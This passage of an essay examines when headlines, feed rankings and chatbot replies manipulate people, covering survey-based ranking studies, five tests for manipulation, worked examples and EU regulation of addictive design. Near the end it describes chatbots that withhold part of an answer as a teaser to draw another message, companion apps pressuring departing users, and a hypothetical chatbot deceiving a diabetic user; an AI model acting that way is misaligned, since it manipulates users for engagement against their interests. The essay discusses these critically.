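Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that we can't infer people's preferences from their actions alone. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward he has earned or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown adds that stopping at a flashy video is barely a decision. So even if choices did reveal preferences, pauses might not. Brown concludes that a recommender designed to respect people's second-order desires could hardly avoid asking them what they want.

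Some evidence suggests that people often reply to posts they don't welcome. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give the full results of the study of 715 X users whose feeds tended to boost posts that conflicted with their values. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. For reposts, the average correlation was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans. For replies, it was close to zero, at −0.07 and 0.06. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to confront someone, as the nurse did, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts to confront. The finding rests on few replies, only 6.8% of the recorded actions, and the study didn't test whether replying caused the mismatch.

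Brown is right that one signal can't separate a welcomed view from a hate-watch, but these results also show where Brown's argument goes too far. A single reply may be friendly or furious, and the person's likes and reposts are some evidence of which it was. A platform can learn how well many signals together separate welcomed views from hate-watches only by asking people and comparing their answers with its predictions.

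### Feeds that rank partly by survey answers

Meta has made this comparison on Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers a single question about how well a video matched their interests. Viewers agreed with fewer than half (48.3%) of the matches identified by the company's older rules. A new model, trained on the survey answers, raised this to 63.2%. It still works largely from predictions of what people will do, such as whether they will like a video. So behaviour contains information about what people say they want, but more than a third of the model's matches are still wrong.

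Meta then used the model's predictions to move videos moderately up or down the feed, and tested the change on more than 10 million people. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar test on 5.1% of a video app's main traffic, in which satisfaction and watch time went up.

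If these results are typical, platforms could please people more without losing engagement. That is compatible with the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which satisfaction and engagement can rise together. But companies have little reason to launch or publicise a change that made people happier but reduced viewing time, so the published results may be better than is typical. Also, in both tests, survey answers were only one influence on a ranking that still relied heavily on engagement.

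The result also depends on the question. If Meta's survey had asked the nurse whether the sneer matched her interests, she might truthfully have said yes, since it was about nurses. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, compares that question with two others: whether a video was worth the viewer's time, and whether she was likely to return for more posts like it. It reports roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question, collected in 18 countries. Answers about returning correlated only moderately with answers about interests (0.58) and about time well spent (0.63). People's intention to return was more closely related to their interests for videos about celebrities, technology or fashion, and to whether the video had been worth their time for videos about learning or do-it-yourself.

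Bakhshi and colleagues favoured the question about returning because it best predicted whether people would come back the next day. When they used it in ranking for 14 days, retention and engagement improved. But people may expect to return to something they wish they could leave alone, just as a smoker could truthfully say he is very likely to buy another pack. A company that picks its survey question by how well the answers predict use risks recreating the problem the survey was meant to solve.

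People's use of a platform and their reports about their experience can also change in different ways. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for up to six months. The rankings promoted constructive posts or reliable news, rather than what each person said they wanted. Hostility between supporters of the two American parties fell slightly. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day and time on Facebook and Reddit fell, while people reported slightly worse experiences overall. Content that is good for public debate isn't necessarily what people want, whether we measure that by clicks or by surveys.

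### Aspirational answers and honest gambles

Survey answers can be aspirational. A reader may tell a newspaper that she wants more reports on the city budget and then scroll past every one for a month. Perhaps she saw the headlines at bad moments, or perhaps she was describing the reader she would like to be. Milli and colleagues note that economists have usually trusted choices more than survey answers, partly because the answers may not predict behaviour.

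Regret can also reflect who a person wants to be. Someone may enjoy looking at pictures of a 1990s film star for ten minutes, then say she regrets it because she thinks a serious person would have read something else. An editor who relied on her stated regret would remove something she liked.

People can also regret a click that was a good decision. A reader can't know what an article contains until she opens it, so every click is a small gamble. Suppose headline A from the earlier example truthfully reads "A new exercise helps one person in four with back pain. How to tell whether it would help you". Eight people with back pain open the article. Two learn that the exercise would help them, while the other six learn that it wouldn't and say they wish they hadn't opened it.

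As before, two of the eight clicks were welcomed and six were regretted, so the score is still −4. But if relief is worth an hour to each person it helps, and reading the article takes a minute, the expected gain from opening it is 0.25 × 60 − 1 = 14 minutes. All eight people knew the odds and made a sensible decision. The simple score counts every welcomed click equally, so it ranks headline B above A, even though A may well be better for readers.

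The plumber headline could produce the same numbers. Six of its eight readers might regret opening the article, and the other two might like old photographs. But its readers expected an astonishing discovery, whereas the readers with back pain knew they would probably be disappointed. We can't see this difference in the share of people who regret clicking, so regret doesn't prove manipulation. A high rate of regret is still a good reason for an editor to check what a headline led people to expect.

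Asking only the people who clicked leaves out those who didn't click but would have been better off if they had. A reader who scrolled past the recall notice and then ate the peanut butter has much more to regret than someone who clicked and wasted a minute, but she isn't counted in the notice's score. Bakhshi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also asking people about videos they had skipped, but people can't regret skipping something if they never find out what was in it.

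A reader can also be glad about a click she was tricked into making. She might open the plumber story to find out what left the police speechless, and discover that one of the old photographs shows her grandmother's shop. A survey would count her click as welcome, though the headline misled her as much as everyone else.

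## Tests for telling manipulation from service

The plumber headline misled the woman who found her grandmother's shop, even though she was glad she had opened the article. So an editor can't judge a headline only by how readers feel afterwards. She also can't wait for philosophers to agree on a definition of manipulation, but she may not need one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill argued in 2022 that for many purposes in applied ethics, defining manipulation matters less than finding the feature of an influence that makes people call it manipulative, and then asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

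Five questions about a hook pick out such features:

- *Disclosure:* would the hook still work if the reader knew how it worked and why someone had used it?
- *Delivery:* does the content supply what the hook led the reader to expect?
- *Fit:* is the emotion proportionate to the facts?
- *Endorsement:* would the reader, later and informed, accept having been drawn in this way?
- *Reason-giving:* does the hook tell the reader anything about whether the item is worth her time?

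### Explaining the hook to the reader

In 2005, Alan Strudler proposed something close to the disclosure test. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour by steps that work "only because the person is unaware" of them. He offered this as sufficient for manipulation but not as a full account of it. On his view, a hook is manipulative if it stops working once the reader understands it, but it may be manipulative even if it keeps working.

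A platform could run the test as an experiment. Half the readers would see an explanatory note above the item, and the other half would see a neutral note of the same length, so that the extra text alone could not explain a difference. For the sneer, the explanatory note might read "We are showing you this because you are likely to reply". If it cut the share of nurses who replied from 8% to 5%, three-eighths of the hook's effect would have depended on the nurses not knowing why they were shown it. Someone would still have to decide whether a hook that keeps five-eighths of its effect "still works".

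The note has to explain the technique without revealing the missing fact. For example, it could read "We left out the name of the branch so that you would tap," and many readers would still tap. If the note had to name the branch, Eastfield, no curiosity gap could pass the test, and neither could a quiz question.

Some harmless influence fails even when the note is fair. A man walks into a restaurant for a quiet dinner and finds thirty friends there for his birthday. His wife's plan worked only because he didn't know about it. The political theorist Robert Goodin's 1980 test handles this case better, because it counts influence as manipulation only if it is both deceptive and against the person's "putative will." The wife deceived her husband, but presumably not against his will. However, the test does not catch the sneer, since nobody deceived the nurse.

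The disclosure test also misses pressure that works even when people recognize it. The companion-app users who stayed to scold their chatbot already knew what it was doing, so they would have learned little from a disclosure.

### Promises and proportion

The idea behind the delivery test is familiar from the ethics of promising, where T. M. Scanlon condemns manipulation as a way of inducing false beliefs and expectations. The test is easy to apply to the plumber headline, and an editor can apply it without knowing anything about her readers' psychology.

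The test depends, though, on whose expectations count. Regular readers of a site that always disappoints them soon expect nothing, so an article about a box of old photographs meets their expectations. A publisher with a worse reputation would therefore pass more easily. We can avoid this by asking what a newcomer who believed the headline would expect, but then the test no longer concerns how the hook affected the person who clicked.

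A publisher can also pass while wasting a good deal of the reader's time, for example by not naming Eastfield until the fourteenth paragraph of the library article. And some hooks make no promise that could be broken. The stranger's sneer was complete as it stood, so the nurse had nothing to wait for.

The fit test comes from Noggle's norm for emotions. Like the Mistake Account, it works better for the parasite headline than for the sneer. The political theorist Keith Dowding offers a standard that doesn't require measuring the emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy include a ban on appealing to emotions that the persuader does not share. An editor can check herself against that rule before she publishes. The rule would count against Ann, who knew that the parasite was rare, but not against Ben, who was terrified of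 it. It is hard to apply to a recommender system, which has no fear or anger to share.

Fit is also a weak test when applied one item at a time. Suppose a reader sees ten accurate reports of burglaries in a week, and each worries her exactly as much as it should. Every report passes the test. But if the software chose those ten because burglaries get clicks, and left out the news that burglary had halved, she may end the week more frightened than the facts warrant.

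### Accepting it afterwards

Endorsement differs from gladness because endorsement is a judgment about the method. The woman who found her grandmother's shop might still object to the headline once she learned that the editor had made up the claim that police were speechless.

Even informed acceptance can come too easily. Someone who has just spent forty minutes on stories like the plumber's has a motive to decide that they were fun, because otherwise she would have to admit that she wasted the time. In other cases the influence produces the approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her critical self-reflection and opens new careers to her. The student may well thank the teacher, but the class helped form the judgment she uses when she approves of the manipulation.

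People can also endorse manipulation that was still wrong to some extent. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya is tempted to return to an abusive partner she has left, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. A year later she might be deeply grateful, but it is still plausible that Irving should have chosen an honest way of helping her if he had one.

An editor could instead ask readers in advance, by offering a setting that hides teasing headlines. Readers would then answer before they had spent time they might want to justify. But they would be judging teasing headlines in general, without seeing the particular one that would later tempt them.

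It is also unclear which of a person's attitudes should count. Imagine a reader who enjoys gossip about 1990s film stars. She wishes she didn't, but she also thinks this wish is snobbery she picked up at university and would like to be rid of it. She accepts a gossip headline if we go by her enjoyment, rejects it if we go by her second-order desire, and probably accepts it again if we go one level higher. The concept of a higher-order desire doesn't specify where to stop. In practice the series is short, because few people have opinions about their opinions about their tastes. But a person may stop only because she is tired of thinking about it, and that gives her last answer no special authority.

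### Asking people which tastes they want to have

Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems should learn these higher attitudes, which they call meta-preferences. They sort tastes by whether the person likes having them. A film someone enjoys and is happy to enjoy is a "righteous pleasure", and one she enjoys but wishes she didn't is a "guilty pleasure". Dislikes divide in the same way, so a person who hates exercise and is ashamed of hating it has a guilty hatred.

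Their proposal is mainly about tastes that change over time, but one of their examples applies to a single moment. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants to eat now without changing her wish to be healthy. If she bought a meal there, a platform that knew about that wish would have some evidence that the purchase didn't reflect everything she wanted. It could use the same kind of evidence to distinguish a nurse who welcomes arguments with strangers from one who is trying to give them up.

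Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could tell people what it has inferred about them. If it has concluded from someone's viewing that she likes 1970s musicals, she can say whether that is right, and if she says it is wrong, the system can treat those viewings as an anomaly. They also suggest asking for consent before a recommendation that would change what a person prefers, just as film classifications warn people about a film's contents before they watch it.

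They concede that a system might avoid all of this by changing users' meta-preferences, and that nobody knows how easy that would be. For example, if a video app persuaded its users to be proud of their temper, they would then approve of everything that followed.

Asking for consent has more ordinary drawbacks when the choice takes a second. The question "This post may make you angry. Show it?" is itself a good hook because it makes people curious about the post. A person who had to answer it before every item would also soon tap "yes" without reading, and her consent would mean about as much as the original click. Choosing once, in a calm moment, for a whole category of posts avoids both problems but is less precise. The nurse might want to see posts that make her angry about thefts from school meals but not about a stranger's manners.

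The proposal doesn't help with a headline that everyone sees, because the editor of the library story writes one version for both readers who love being teased and readers who hate it.

### What the hook tells the reader

The reason-giving test comes from Klenk's idea that some methods of influence reveal reasons and others do not. Klenk asked what the influencer aimed at, but an editor can check whether the headline itself reveals reasons, whatever she intended when she wrote it.

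As it stands the test is too easy to pass, because nearly every hook tells the reader something. The plumber headline at least tells her that the article is about a plumber. A stricter version would compare two groups of readers, those for whom the article is worth the time and those for whom it isn't:

sorting ratio = share of the first group who tap ÷ share of the second group who tap

A ratio of 1 means that the hook does not help people decide whether to read the article. Suppose 1,000 people see the library story, and the article is worth reading only for the 100 who use the Eastfield branch, because it explains where their reserved books will go. With the teasing headline, people can't tell which branch is closing, so 3% of each group tap. With "Eastfield library to close in March", 10% of Eastfield's users tap and 1% of everyone else.

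| Headline | Taps from the 100 | Taps from the 900 | Total | Sorting ratio | Share of taps that were worth it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is which one" | 3 | 27 | 30 | 1 | 10% |
| "Eastfield library to close" | 10 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 53% |

In these invented figures, the teaser gets more taps, but the headline that names the branch brings more than three times as many of the right people to the article. A ratio below 1 would be a bad sign. The parasite headline could produce one if the readers who tap are mostly anxious people who will lose a night's sleep over it.

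To calculate the ratio, however, an editor has to know for whom the article was worth reading, so she must either ask people or decide for them. A good reason to open something can also come from outside the hook. The words "Read this now" contain no information about an article, but if they come from a woman's sister, who knows her taste, they may be a very good reason to read it. An item's position in a feed can look like a similar recommendation. But if the software put the sneer at the top because the nurse was likely to reply, its position was no evidence of whether it was worth reading.

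### Four harder examples

A mystery novel opens with a housekeeper finding her employer dead behind a locked door. The author knows who did it but doesn't tell the reader for three hundred pages. The author withholds far more than the library headline did, and for much longer, yet hardly anyone would call this manipulation in a sense that matters. The presumption against manipulation seems to lapse here, as in the theatre.

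The novel passes most of the tests easily. Readers know how mysteries work, they expect a solution and usually get one, and the first page is a fair sample of the prose. Fit is harder to apply because the death is fictional, but we can ask whether the dread suits the events of the story. The novel differs from the headline because its readers value the wait. Naming the killer on page one would spoil what they paid for, while naming Eastfield in the headline would give the reader what she tapped to find out. So an editor who withholds a fact could ask whether the reader would lose anything by getting it at once. By this test, a headline may hide the score of last night's final, at least for people who recorded the match. A novelist who never solves the crime fails the delivery test but hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, because a reader may come to see the missing answer as the point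 of the book.

A charity's appeal shows a photograph of a thin four-year-old girl. Most donors know that the charity chose the picture to move them, and many would give even if the charity disclosed in a caption that it had raised more money than eleven other pictures. Their pity is proportionate, since a hungry child deserves it.

The problem is more likely to be what donors expect. If the text implies that £20 will feed this girl, and the money goes into a general fund that digs wells, the appeal fails on delivery, though one more sentence would fix that. The photograph also does little to show whether the charity is any good, because an incompetent charity could print the same picture. That is a reason to publish the charity's results next to the photograph, but it doesn't seem a reason to remove it, since people need to know both that the need is real and that their money will help to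 meet it.

A retired teacher opens the app every evening to be furious with strangers. She enjoys it, and when her son asks if she would rather read a book, she says she has thought about it and getting angry keeps her young. In Ashton and Franklin's terms, her outrage is a righteous pleasure. She knows why she is shown the posts, they give her what she came for, and she accepts the arrangement no matter how often she is asked.

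Only the test of fit counts against the posts, because her fury may be far greater than the strangers deserve. But if a poor fit were enough to make something manipulative, a horror film would manipulate people who buy tickets to be terrified. The comparison is imperfect because the film's audience knows the monster isn't real, whereas the strangers are real and she may vote based on what she comes to believe about them. If she insults them, they have a complaint. She seems to have none herself, unless she approves of the posts only because she hasn't noticed something, such as how few people hold the views that enrage her.

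The nurse could see the same sneer, in the same place because it was predicted to get the same reply, and have every reason to object. A platform would have to know which of the two women it was dealing with. It couldn't learn that from a label on the post, or from a reply, because both women replied.

The last example is a chatbot that holds back part of an answer. A student asks it to solve an equation, and it works through every step except the final one, which it leaves for her. Another user asks about a haircut, and the chatbot mentions one mistake stylists make without saying what it is, as in the teasers that ChatGPT users complained about in March 2026. Both answers are incomplete and likely to prompt another message.

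A good test is whether withholding something would still work if its purpose were disclosed. A good tutor already tells the student, "I've left out the last step so that you can try it yourself," and saying so makes the exercise work better. Telling a user "I've left out the mistake so that you'll send another message" would probably end the conversation. The student benefits from the omission, as a mystery reader does, while the user waiting to hear the mistake only has to type again. It also matters whether the missing content is ever delivered, since there may be no mistake to reveal.

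A chatbot has less excuse for a teaser than a newspaper does, because the user asked it a question, while nobody had asked the editor which library would close. A chatbot that leaves out a fact it could have included in the same sentence falls short of the user's request, even if it supplies the fact a moment later. The same complaint would apply to the tutor's missing step if the student had said she was in a hurry and only wanted the answer.

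### The accounts and the six cases

The table collects the verdicts of the main accounts. "Yes" means that the influence counts as manipulation.

| Account | Kept promise | Empty promise | True alarm | Inflated alarm | Fitting anger | Baited anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Too little reflection, on the strictest reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
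| Covert influence | No | Yes, if she believes it | No | Probably | No | Probably |
| Mistake Account, influencer's norms | No, at lunch | Yes, if the editor knew | No | Yes, unless the editor shares the fear | No, if the reporter is sincere | Probably not |
| Mistake Account, objective norms | No, at lunch | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depends how much anger was due |
| Indifference view | Yes, if chosen only for taps | Yes, if chosen only for taps | No, if meant to inform | Yes, if chosen only for taps | No, if meant to inform | Yes |

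Cohen's account has no row because it produces a score and not a verdict.

Two of the accounts treat all six cases alike, so they can't be used to tell one hook from another. The others largely agree about the plumber, the parasite, the recall notice and the theft, but disagree about the library headline and the sneer.

Each hook that at least one account counts as manipulation does badly on a different test. The plumber headline fails on delivery, the parasite headline fails on fit, and the library headline fails on reason-giving. The sneer fails on disclosure if the note would have stopped the nurse. The recall notice and the theft report pass all four tests. An editor who used only one test would therefore miss most of what people complain about, while an editor who rejected every headline that failed any test would be stricter about the library story than most of the accounts are.

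### Where European law draws its line

Legislators can't leave the answer at "it depends", and most of them have added a threshold of harm or scale.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative uses of AI that meet four conditions. The system must use techniques that work below a person's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Their aim or effect must be to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

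The article does not cover an editor who writes a headline by hand, because she is not an AI system. The ranking software that showed the nurse the sneer is more likely to be covered, and she wrote a reply that she would not otherwise have written. But it is doubtful that the technique was purposefully manipulative, and a spoiled lunch break is not significant harm. The harm condition would exclude almost every click in the six cases. A single choice could still meet it, for example if a chatbot deceived a diabetic user into skipping her insulin one evening.

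Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regulators instead examine how a whole service manages its risks. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, the European Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender system. It said constant new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok's tools for limiting screen time are easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

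The European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system less "engagement-oriented". A Verfassungsblog commentary published four days later, *Press-Release Governance* (2026), describes the legal basis as contestable and the decision as largely strategic and symbolic.

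A newer finding deals more directly with how a system scores an item. On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission addressed "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image are shown more and more of them. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) quotes a senior official as explaining that February's findings concerned features such as notifications, while November's concerned the algorithm itself. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to people's express choices, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what people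 explicitly say they prefer. The Commission is making a version of the argument that a pause over a video is poor evidence of what someone wants.

All three findings were still preliminary in early December 2026, and the Commission had not fined either company over them. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that both companies could still offer commitments but that neither had offered anything satisfactory (Eunews, 2026). Meta has since settled a separate dispute with the Commission over how users report illegal content, but the addiction case continues, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. TikTok rejects the November finding and points out that it already offers a feed without personalised content. Deutschlandfunk's *Suchtgefahr* (2026)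 adds that the case about TikTok's continuous playing of videos is also still open.

None of these findings could apply to a single click, because the complaint in each is about what repeated use does to people. But if TikTok did drop viewing time from its formula, that would change which video each person sees next, and so slightly change every click, even though no particular click had been unlawful.

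### Proposals that could reach one click

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a law with a lower threshold, the Digital Fairness Act. Article 10(1) of the draft would bar businesses from designing or running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. Article 25 covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer and data-protection law already covers, whereas Article 10(1) would apply to any trader with an online interface.

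The article does not require significant harm. Another clause in the draft treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which might bring small choices within the law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say that this consolidates an interpretation that had already emerged under the older directive on unfair commercial practices. A companion app that answers a goodbye with talk of a selfie attempts to influence that decision, so even one such message might fall within the law.

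It is less clear whether the ban covers headlines. A court would have to decide whether the wording of a story is part of a trader's interface or simply its content, and whether a reader who opens a free article is making an economic choice. The plumber headline is the most likely to fall under the ban, because it deceives people. The library headline would count only if a court found it manipulative, and judges would face the same disagreement about that as the philosophers.

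The draft would also let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak calls it a "historic mistake" to offer only an opt-out, and the Belgian Social Democrat Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an "off" switch hidden in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user. Their argument is partly about which choice counts as evidence, because if the features start switched on, people who never open the settings will look as though they had accepted them. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only twelve months after adoption.

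Cass Sunstein's proposal is broader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues in a 2025 book for a right against manipulation and applies it to artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", his word for deliberate obstacles that discourage people from doing something, such as cancelling a subscription. He doubts that anyone can define the ordinary concept of manipulation precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right if it identifies the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate.

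A single act can infringe an individual right, such as the right not to be defrauded, so Sunstein's proposal could in principle cover one click. Whether it would depends on how far the approximate definition extends. The definition could easily include a headline that invents speechless police officers. To include the library headline, a legislator would have to let readers sue over the word "Eastfield" and find a way to exclude the quiz question and the mystery novel.
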